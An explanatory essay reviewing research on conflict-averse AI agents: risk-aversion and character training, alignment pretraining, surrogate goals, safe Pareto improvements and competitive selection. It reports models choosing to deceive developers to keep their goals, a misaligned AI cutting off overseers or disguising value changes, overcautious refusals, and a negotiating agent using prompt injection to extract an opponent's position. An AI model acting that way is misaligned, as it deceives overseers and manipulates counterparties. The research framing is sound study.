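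One way to limit the harm to Ash is to make the agent risk-averse only about its own pay. Thornley and MacAskill compare AI systems to hedge fund traders, who are usually cautious with their own money but have bonuses designed to make them take more risks with the fund's. Ash's agent could likewise be cautious about its wages and still bargain for Ash like any other negotiator. But it would then be no more reluctant than other negotiators to take Birch to court, so most of the benefit of risk aversion would be lost. It would still protect against conflicts that an AI starts for its own purposes.

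A rival could also try to bribe the agent. Thornley and MacAskill think this is unlikely to work, because a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how big it is, and it should trust its developer more than a stranger. That is reasonable as long as developers keep their promises and outsiders can't prove that they would keep theirs. But a rival AI that could prove it would pay might need to offer very little.

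### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can train an AI on gambles over a few dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Researchers therefore need to find out whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to large ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then tested them with astronomically large prizes. Before training, one small model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of the astronomical cases. After training on worked examples of the right choice, it did so in about 70 per cent. This is a big change, but the model still chose wrongly in almost a third of cases, which is too often for a failsafe. The prizes were also hypothetical, and a model may behave differently when they are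 real.

Another method is to describe the character a model should have and train it to fit the description. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short "constitutions" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions acted as a teacher. They then trained the model to match the teacher without being given the constitution, using 960 open-ended situations, such as how to divide a research budget. The training did not include the menus of numbered gambles used in the main test.

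All four models became cautious when they had the constitution in their instructions, but training worked unevenly. Two Gemma models came close to matching their teachers. Two Qwen models improved much less on the main test. When the researchers changed the test's format, though, the best Qwen students made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. Some of those models had apparently learned a template for answering, because they often staked the whole budget on the gamble when asked to choose freely instead of from a menu.

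Dhoot and colleagues found that statements describing the model itself worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation, and that adding worked examples often made the results worse. If this holds for conflict too, "I don't want to harm the other side" might be more effective than a list of disputes to settle. This is only a guess, because they didn't test bargaining or responses to threats.

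### Unwanted traits

Training a model to have one trait can also give it others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed an explanation called the persona selection model, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, rewarding a model for turning down gambles also affects what sort of character it simulates.

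Many different traits could lead an agent to turn down gambles, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest that training for risk aversion might produce an agent that is unambitious, timid, easily satisfied or full of regret when a bet fails. Timidity would be especially bad in a dispute, because a timid agent may give way to anyone who sounds angry, whereas a risk-averse agent can still refuse a demand when refusing is safer.

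There are early signs of such side effects. In the experiment by Dhoot and colleagues, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards. Other changes, such as in power-seeking, were smaller or less consistent, and general ability hardly changed.

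The preference for immediate rewards matters for conflict because cooperating and refusing an extorter both often depend on what agents expect to gain from later interactions. In the earlier example, refusing a demand left the target 40 worse off than paying and was worthwhile only because it prevented future threats, so a short-sighted agent would pay. Training meant to make AI systems safer could therefore make them easier to exploit, even if it never taught them to concede.

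Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 per cent fall in its appetite for risk. Developers should therefore measure how cautious a model already is before training it to be more cautious.

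Risk aversion can be dangerous even in a well-meaning AI. Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining it with the goal of maximising welfare. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was strongly averse to bad outcomes might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. People concerned about s-risks have particular reason to heed this warning, because they would be tempted to give an AI an intense aversion to terrible futures. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is better suited to an AI that mainly follows instructions within fixed limits.

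### Changing what models read

Developers might also shape a model's dispositions through the text it learns from before it is trained as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. They then had each model choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. When synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1 per cent of the text, the rate fell to 9 per cent. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

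Filtering out most of the text about AI helped less, lowering the rate from 45 per cent to 31. Several proposals for reducing spite involve removing vengeful or spiteful examples from the data, but adding examples of AI systems that settle disputes without malice might do more. The effect of the added documents also lasted after both models received the same assistant training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

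Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily undo this kind of influence. They took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a charter for sending out trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The new model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

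The two results are compatible. Tice and colleagues used ordinary assistant training, which wasn't designed to contradict what the models had read, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately introduced a contradiction. What a model reads seems to guide its behavior unless later training contradicts it. A developer could fill a model's early training data with examples of magnanimous negotiators and still end up with a spiteful model after a few contests that reward only the winner. It is therefore probably more important to fix the rewards in later training than to change what the model reads early on.

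Describing a trait without demonstrating it also worked less well. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning. Reading about the charter raised the model's obedience to those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, but the gain shrank when the reading described the rules without showing anyone following them. This is a problem for dispositions meant for catastrophic disputes, because developers can write stories about such disputes but can't let a model practise in a real one.

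## Redirecting threats without conceding more

Teaching an agent to demand less or to dislike gambles tends to lower its share of whatever is in dispute. Some researchers would rather leave the agent's demands and concessions unchanged and reduce the damage when bargaining fails. If the agent gives in no more often than before, extorters have no new reason to threaten it.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives threats a harmless target. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. So Alice changes her goals to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays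 alive.

People can't easily rewrite their own goals, but developers might be able to give such goals to AI agents. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use an example from business. This time Alice is the one making threats. She wants Bob's firm to leave the local market, and she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it. Bob has an AI agent that handles such disputes. A surrogate goal would work like this:

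1. Before any threat arrives, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
2. He convinces Alice that the agent really has this goal.
3. Alice threatens to burn $100 unless Bob's firm leaves. Carrying this out would be no more expensive for her than the advertisements, and the threat is just as likely to work.
4. The agent responds as it would have responded to the threat of advertisements, so it may well give in.
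5. If it refuses, Alice burns the money and Bob's business is unharmed.

In the earlier extortion example, the threatened harm was 1,000 and the target gave in to 90 per cent of demands for 20. It lost 118 per threat on average, 18 from concessions and 100 from executed threats. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would eliminate the loss from executed threats but not the loss from concessions. The extorter would still earn 17.5 per threat, so it would have no reason to object or to make more threats.

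Oesterheld and colleagues compare surrogate goals with two alternatives. Bob could commit his agent never to give in, but that would make Alice worse off, so she might resist it. He could also pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone, but then, unlike with a surrogate goal, he would have to estimate how much her threats were worth to her.

### Making a rival aim at the surrogate

The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes Bob has it. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten to run the advertisements, and Bob will be no better off. Baumann points out that an agent that already has a surrogate goal would prefer to keep it secret, because telling people about it invites threats. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start. Rivals that could inspect or simulate the system might be able to check that it has the goal.

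The agent's response also has to stay the same. Bob will be tempted to change it, because burning money does him no harm and he would like his agent to ignore threats to do it. But if Alice discovers that the agent ignores them, she will go back to threatening advertisements. If the agent instead gives in more readily than before, extortion becomes more profitable and Alice will make more threats. Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning they make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to maintain as the world changes. If better mining made platinum cheap, for example, threatening to make a platinum sphere would become cheaper too.

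If an agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to threats against his real interests, but this would also change how it treats people who have never heard of the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), instead describes making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out. If burning $80 put as much pressure on the agent as $100 of advertisements, Alice would save $20 whenever she carried out a threat. That could compensate her for the risk that the agent doesn't care about burned money, but it also makes extortion a little more profitable. In the earlier example, lowering the extorter's cost from 5 to 4 lets it break even when the target gives in 17 per cent of the time instead of 20.

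The new goal shouldn't affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Baumann chose a specific sphere because such spheres hardly ever occur otherwise. He also suggests a goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat, but the agent must then distinguish threats from ordinary trade, and that distinction often depends on disputed norms. He would have the agent treat larger spheres as worse, so that an extorter who wanted to raise the stakes would threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

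Surrogate goals raise further problems when several agents have them. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, and Bob may prefer to threaten her life instead. The family would need to choose surrogate goals that overlap as much as their real ones do. Baumann doesn't know how large numbers of agents could coordinate on this, and some agents might gain by choosing a less common goal that fewer people threaten.

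Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that surrogate goals would be unstable. Once Alice truly cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect it as she had to adopt the first to protect her life. She also has a reason to stop caring about the sphere, so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could make herself care about keeping her new goals. He admits that committing never to change them again could be a mistake if she later found a better reason to change them.

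### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which helps at least one bargainer and harms none, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert lying between them. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. If both countries raise armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

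| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands the desert | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The −3s stand for a devastating war. The countries could instead send only their leaders to claim the desert. If both did so, there would be no war and each would get 1. But neither country wants to be the only one without an army, because it would get −5 while the armed country got 5.

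Suppose both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country. The parliaments could pay the commissions accordingly. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have caused a war, the leaders clash instead and each country gets 1 rather than −3, while all other outcomes stay the same.

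On average, each country gains 4 times the probability of war. If each commission independently demands the desert a quarter of the time, the probability of war is 1 in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If each demands it half the time, the average payoff rises from 0 to 1. The improvement counts as safe because the parliaments don't need to know or agree on how often the commissions will demand the desert.

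Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, or Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland. The commissions also have to act on the −3 rather than the true payoffs. Under the true payoffs, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would always demand it and get 1 each. Aliceland would then get 1 in cases where it would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed and got 2.

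Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions: they never choose an option when a different one would be better whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The second assumption is plausible for negotiators who look only at payoffs, but less so for people or language models, which may respond to how a situation is described. A commissioner might risk a clash between leaders more readily than a war, even if she would be paid the same after either.

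The two sides could instead try to agree on a fair outcome, such as tossing a coin for the desert, but this can fail when each expects the other to back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show this with the game of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In one version, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. A coin toss to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each. But a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse the coin toss. If both drivers are this confident, they can't agree on any outcome. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to agree about who would have won.

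### How much of the harm an improvement removes

Bargainers may lack representatives whose goals they can change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) develops a method for such cases based on token games, in which the players' choices have no effect by themselves. For example, two drivers might each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, after committing to what they will do in the real game for each possible pair of slips. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's more recent work, the drivers can also commit to pay each other, burn money or pay an outsider.

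The drivers are now playing for real payoffs, so two "dare" slips must still lead to the worst result, or their incentives would change. In one example, where one driver also has a third option, two "dare" slips lead to a lottery between crashing and both swerving, which is worth −2 to each driver, compared with −9 for a certain crash. In another, the improvement raises one driver's payoff from −9 to −6 and leaves the other's at −9, so an improvement can be safe and still remove little of the harm. A surrogate goal can remove all of it, because only the agent has to dislike the result.

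Two drivers could also sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". That payment would replace the crash and leave them as badly off as the crash would have. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers can split the sale price whatever happens next. This assumes that the parties could pay a sum as bad for them as the outcome it replaces. That might work for a lawsuit, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a war that threatens their survival.

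To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments offered improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. However, payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let the players fight over who gets the gains. Random games are also weak evidence of how often real disputes have a structure that allows these improvements.

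Finding an improvement can also be difficult. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* proves that finding one by restricting and re-rewarding representatives is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Finding one in a token game is much easier.

### Simulating a war instead of fighting it

Agents could also commit to bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, to simulate a war and accept the result. DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which one champion fights for each side, as a historical precedent. In the 100-unit dispute between Ash and Birch, a real fight destroys 40 units and leaves each side with 30 on average. A simulated fight destroys nothing, so if the winner takes all 100 units, each side gets 50 on average.

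Simulated conflict can replace a real war only if the loser honours the result, even when it thinks it would win a real war. The simulation also has to be accurate, which may require each side to reveal weapons it wants to keep secret. Agents therefore need to be able to make binding promises and share information safely, and those abilities could prevent many wars anyway. Simulated conflict is most useful when agents have those abilities but have made incompatible demands.

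*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a more general method called renegotiation. Each agent submits a program that sets its demands. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs replace the destructive outcome with one that is better for both agents.

The replacement needn't be peaceful. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to seize control without using the device. Both prefer this to the doomsday device, but people caught between them might still suffer terribly.

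### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they responded to ordinary threats. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

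The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models tended never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones. The results show how closely a model can copy its response from one kind of threat to another, but not how often it would give in without those instructions.

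They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers train a model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version.
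- **Three steps with trained translation:** This works like the method above, but the researchers fine-tune the model to do the rewriting.

Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision sees only the rewritten threat. If it knew that the threat was a surrogate, it might refuse to give in, reasoning that its user would come to no harm.

The researchers scored each method by comparing the model's original probability of giving in to an ordinary threat with its new probability of giving in to the matching surrogate threat. They squared the difference and averaged the results across scenarios. If a model originally gave in to the ordinary threat 60 per cent of the time and now gives in to the surrogate threat 70 per cent of the time, the squared difference is 0.1², or 0.01. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage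 points.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from 20 responses per scenario, so the estimates can differ by chance. If a model had a 50% probability of giving in to each threat, the average squared difference between the estimates would still be 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the squared difference expected from chance. This makes the score accurate on average, but some scores come out below zero.

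Fine-tuning worked best, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting was much worse. Prompting also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other two methods left those responses almost unchanged. Models learned better from their own earlier responses than from those of GPT-4, a more powerful model.

Fine-tuning had larger side effects than the three-step method. To measure them, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. In some, a bush fire endangered a house with cash inside. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points across models, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't. The researchers thought the larger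 change would usually be unacceptable.

GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Prompting made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse questions about its attitudes. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, apparently mostly because the model refused more often. A refusal could be dangerous in a real dispute, since the threatener may treat it as a decision not to give in.

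The models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Newer models might follow a simple instruction much better, so the poor results for prompting may be out of date. They might also be better at noticing that a rewritten threat is a substitute. The experiment gives more lasting evidence that developers need to test for side effects as well as responses to threats.

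The experiment also didn't include a second agent that had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. The three-step method could be hard to make credible, because a rival would have to check the surrounding software as well as the model, and be sure that nobody would later switch off the rewriting step. Real threats are also harder to translate. Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with friendly ones of his own, but there is no obvious equivalent when Alice burns money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a more realistic test.

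### Bargaining harder because failure is safer

Safe Pareto improvements make agents better off for any given set of strategies, but agents may change their strategies if they expect failure to be less harmful. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In the simulated fight between Ash and Birch, each side expects 50 if they fail to agree. If they bargain with this in mind, neither will accept less than 50, so the bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to a single point.

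DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose a less generous fallback that leaves each agent no worse off than if it had conceded completely. Suppose Ash and Birch have both locked in demands for 60. Either could have got 40 by conceding completely, so the fallback gives each of them 40 and wastes the other 20 units. Both still do better than they would by fighting, which would give each an average of 30, but no better than they would by giving in.

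Even this fallback can encourage higher demands. As before, suppose that two flexible agents get 50 each, and that when a locked agent meets a flexible one, they get 60 and 40. Without a fallback, locking is risky, and if each agent locks half the time, both average 45. With the fallback, two locked agents get 40 each, so locking is never worse than staying flexible, and it is better when the other agent is flexible. Both agents therefore lock and get 40. The fallback prevents every fight but leaves both agents worse off than when they averaged 45. People whom a fight would have harmed may still prefer this outcome.

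An agent may therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if its rival won't demand more because of it. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Participation independence means that Ash demands what Ash would have demanded if Birch had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that Ash demands what Ash would have demanded if Ash had known beforehand that Birch would not take part.

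Suppose Ash demands 60 whether or not Birch takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that Birch wouldn't. Ash satisfies participation independence because its demand doesn't depend on Birch's actual choice. It violates foreknowledge independence because it asked for more, hoping the fallback would protect it. If Birch demands 50 and doesn't take part, the demands total 110 and the two sides fight. They would have settled if Ash had never heard of the fallback.

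DiGiovanni thinks the case for participation independence is clearer, and isn't sure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The example in which both agents end up with 40 is one reason to want foreknowledge independence. The agents choose their demands without seeing whether the other has accepted the fallback, so they satisfy participation independence but are still worse off.

Developers might achieve foreknowledge independence by giving an agent its surrogate goal before anyone decides what it will demand. An agent that dislikes burned money has a reason to avoid demands that provoke threats, whereas a developer who sets the demands first, knowing that any threat will be harmless, has much less reason for restraint.

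Birch might also refuse to take part and then demand more from agents that do. Ash could discourage this by offering the fallback only to rivals that don't penalise it for taking part. But Ash would then have to verify what Birch would have demanded if Ash had not taken part, which is harder than verifying Birch's actual demands. Birch might instead base its demands on a crude signal, such as whether Ash uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

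Finally, the two sides may insist on different improvements. If Ash will accept only a simulated war and Birch only a fixed split, they get neither. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that, under certain conditions, agents can avoid this if each offers a set of fallbacks, none of which gives its rival more than a complete concession would. Their results assume that agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other programs. DiGiovanni suspects that agents need not commit at the same time but has not fully checked.

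### Early commitments that close the option

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. But people or early AI systems might accidentally make this impossible. For example, an early agent might bind its successors to answer every refusal with real force, which would prevent them from ever accepting a simulated war instead.

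Ordinary safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because a misaligned AI could have reason to cut off contact with its overseers or to describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid the problem by adding the surrogate goal themselves before deployment.

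If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, a developer that waits too long may also lose the option, because its AI may already have made such commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to look for cases in which current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep safe Pareto improvements available where this takes little effort. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material, so developers probably shouldn't rely on them to notice when a commitment would rule out such an improvement.

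### What remains of the extortion objection

The objection that accommodation attracts threats largely does not apply to a surrogate goal, provided the goal changes neither how often the agent gives in nor the extorter's costs. A perfect surrogate goal adds no concessions, so even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify it if it had no serious side effects.

A surrogate goal also makes accommodation more favourable relative to refusal. In the earlier example with a harm of 60, refusal was the better policy only if it cut threats to below 40 per cent of their former number. If a surrogate goal protects the accommodating agent's principal, that threshold falls to 30 per cent. For a harm of 1,000, it falls from about 12 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

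But threats succeed as often as before. Baumann says that a surrogate goal doesn't stop an agent from losing resources to extortion, or keep a malicious rival from using them to grow stronger. An agent that would have surrendered its computer chips to prevent a massacre will now surrender them to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere.

A developer could combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing more threats. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that anyone who punishes the agent for refusing will target the surrogate. But extorters might anticipate the later refusals, which would give them less reason to cooperate with the surrogate goal.

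Surrogate goals also fail against rivals who want the harm itself. An extorter with even mild spite gets some satisfaction from hurting Bob's business and none from burning its own money, so it will prefer to threaten Bob with the advertisements. A state that attacks because it fears a rival's growing strength wants to destroy real weapons, and a surrogate goal gives it no substitute target. Developers would still need to keep their agents free of spite and find ways to reassure frightened rivals.

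## Adopting the disposition when other developers do not

A developer that builds a conflict-averse agent still has to persuade people to use it. A company wants a negotiating agent that wins, and a government in a border dispute wants an AI adviser that won't back down easily. If a conflict-averse agent gets worse results than a tough one, customers will switch. Its developer will then lose revenue and influence to the developers of tougher agents, and may end up with no say in how the most widely used agents behave.

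### Why a firm would choose a tough agent

Suppose there are two kinds of agent. Two accommodating agents split the 100 units evenly. An accommodating agent that meets a tough one always settles, and gets 40. Two tough agents also split evenly if they settle, but with probability d they fight, which leaves each with 30 on average. Each can therefore expect

50(1 − d) + 30d = 50 − 20d

If Birch's agent is accommodating, Ash gets 60 with a tough agent and 50 with an accommodating one. If Birch's agent is tough, Ash gets 40 with an accommodating agent and 50 − 20d with a tough one, which is 48 if tough pairs fight one time in ten. A tough agent is therefore better for Ash in both cases as long as tough pairs fight less than half the time, which puts the two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma where choosing a tough agent is defecting.

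Ash's choice also affects people who have no part in the dispute. Suppose every fight does 200 units of damage to outsiders, such as customers who lose a service or civilians near a battlefield. When Ash accommodates a tough Birch, Ash loses 8, Birch gains 12, and outsiders avoid an average loss of 20. Economists call this damage an external cost. A firm that sends a tough agent into a dispute is like a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river while people downstream bear the harm. Ash's owners could understand all this and still choose the tough agent, because they would bear the whole loss from restraint and receive none of the benefit.

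### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the most general version of the competitive objection in 2023. He argued that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. Developers build agents with different goals and limits and base each version on the last, and customers adopt some versions far more than others. Selection tends to favour selfishness, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where agents expect favours in return. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will exist between advanced AI and people. Even if some developers build unselfish agents, he expects less scrupulous agents to outcompete them.

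The 100-unit dispute gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose many firms meet at random and gradually switch to whichever kind of agent earns more.

| Chance that two tough agents fight | Average result for each of them | Firms that end up with tough agents | Disputes that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 100% | 10% |
| 40% | 42 | 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 34 | 62.5% | 31% |
| 100% | 30 | 50% | 25% |

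Accommodating agents die out if pairs of tough agents fight less than half the time. If those pairs fight more often, some accommodating agents survive, because a firm with mostly tough rivals does better by avoiding fights. But accommodating agents never make up more than half the population, even when every meeting between tough agents ends in a fight.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks draws too strong a conclusion from his three conditions, because a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Engineers change AI systems on purpose, often in large leaps, and firms borrow ideas from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich suggest that domestication is a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and they can choose docile ones even when they compete with other breeders. Similarly,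 fierce competition between AI firms need not produce ruthless AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will evolve to dominate their owners, but a much weaker one to the worry about conflict between AI systems, because people also breed guard dogs. A guard dog obeys its owner and is aggressive towards strangers, and its owner wants both traits. Similarly, Ash wants an agent that follows Ash's instructions and is tough on Birch. Human control over selection could make agents safer for their users without making them any less likely to fight each other.

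In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They argue that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people are still breeding such AIs for traits they value. He also thinks that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will turn out alike, just as dog breeders have produced very different dogs.

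Boudry replies that the problem comes from what buyers want, which is a more hopeful view than blaming evolution. His example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents. People choose the coding tests that largely decide which agents produce successors. If the test were profit in negotiations, the same process would probably produce hard bargainers. A test that also counted the damage from failed negotiations would favour different agents, but someone would need a reason to use it.

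The two sides also disagree about how much caution the uncertainty justifies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that restricting a technology also harms people by depriving them of its benefits. The principle supports arguments both for and against making agents conflict-averse, since a war and a large concession can both be irreversible.

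Boudry agrees with his critics about AI systems that copy themselves in the wild, where nobody chooses which ones survive. He supports banning their release. Müller and his colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they think this control must be "absolute and complete". Such control would prevent blind selection, but customers could still ask for tough agents.

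### Whether toughness pays

The competitive objection assumes that tough agents earn more. Several experiments have tested this with language models, and their results are mixed.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in over 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One very warm entry told its agent to thank the other side sincerely and always be nice, while a very dominant one told its agent to lie, issue threats and never show weakness.

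In negotiations over several issues, where a good deal could benefit both sides, an agent whose instructions scored 50 points higher for warmth earned about 130 more points on average, compared with a baseline of about 1,200. It did so by reaching more deals. In the statistical model, raising warmth from 0 to 50 increases the chance of a deal from about 57 to 65 per cent. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmer agent earned about 30 points less, out of roughly 1,800. A similar increase in dominance added about 20 points per deal, but had no clear effect once failed negotiations were included.

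So warm agents gave up a little in each agreement but more than made up for it by agreeing more often. When the two sides were dividing a fixed amount, warmth again led to more deals, but neither trait had a clear effect on how much an agent got.

These results are encouraging but don't show that accommodating agents do better. An agent with friendly instructions can still bargain firmly, and the people who wrote friendly instructions may also have been better at writing instructions. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in points. The competition probably understates how much a tough agent can lose, because agents that failed to agree simply walked away, whereas a failed negotiation between Ash and Birch destroys 40 units. It may also understate how much an accommodating agent can lose, because one-off negotiations give rivals little chance to learn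 that an agent gives in.

The agent that claimed the most value planted instructions in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, a trick called prompt injection, and then pressed for better terms. Its opponents rated the experience worse than with about 96 per cent of other agents. This counted against it in the competition, but a company buying a negotiator might not care. The best all-round entry prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and hid its preparation from the other side. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. A developer could therefore make an agent pleasant to deal with and still protect it from exploitation.

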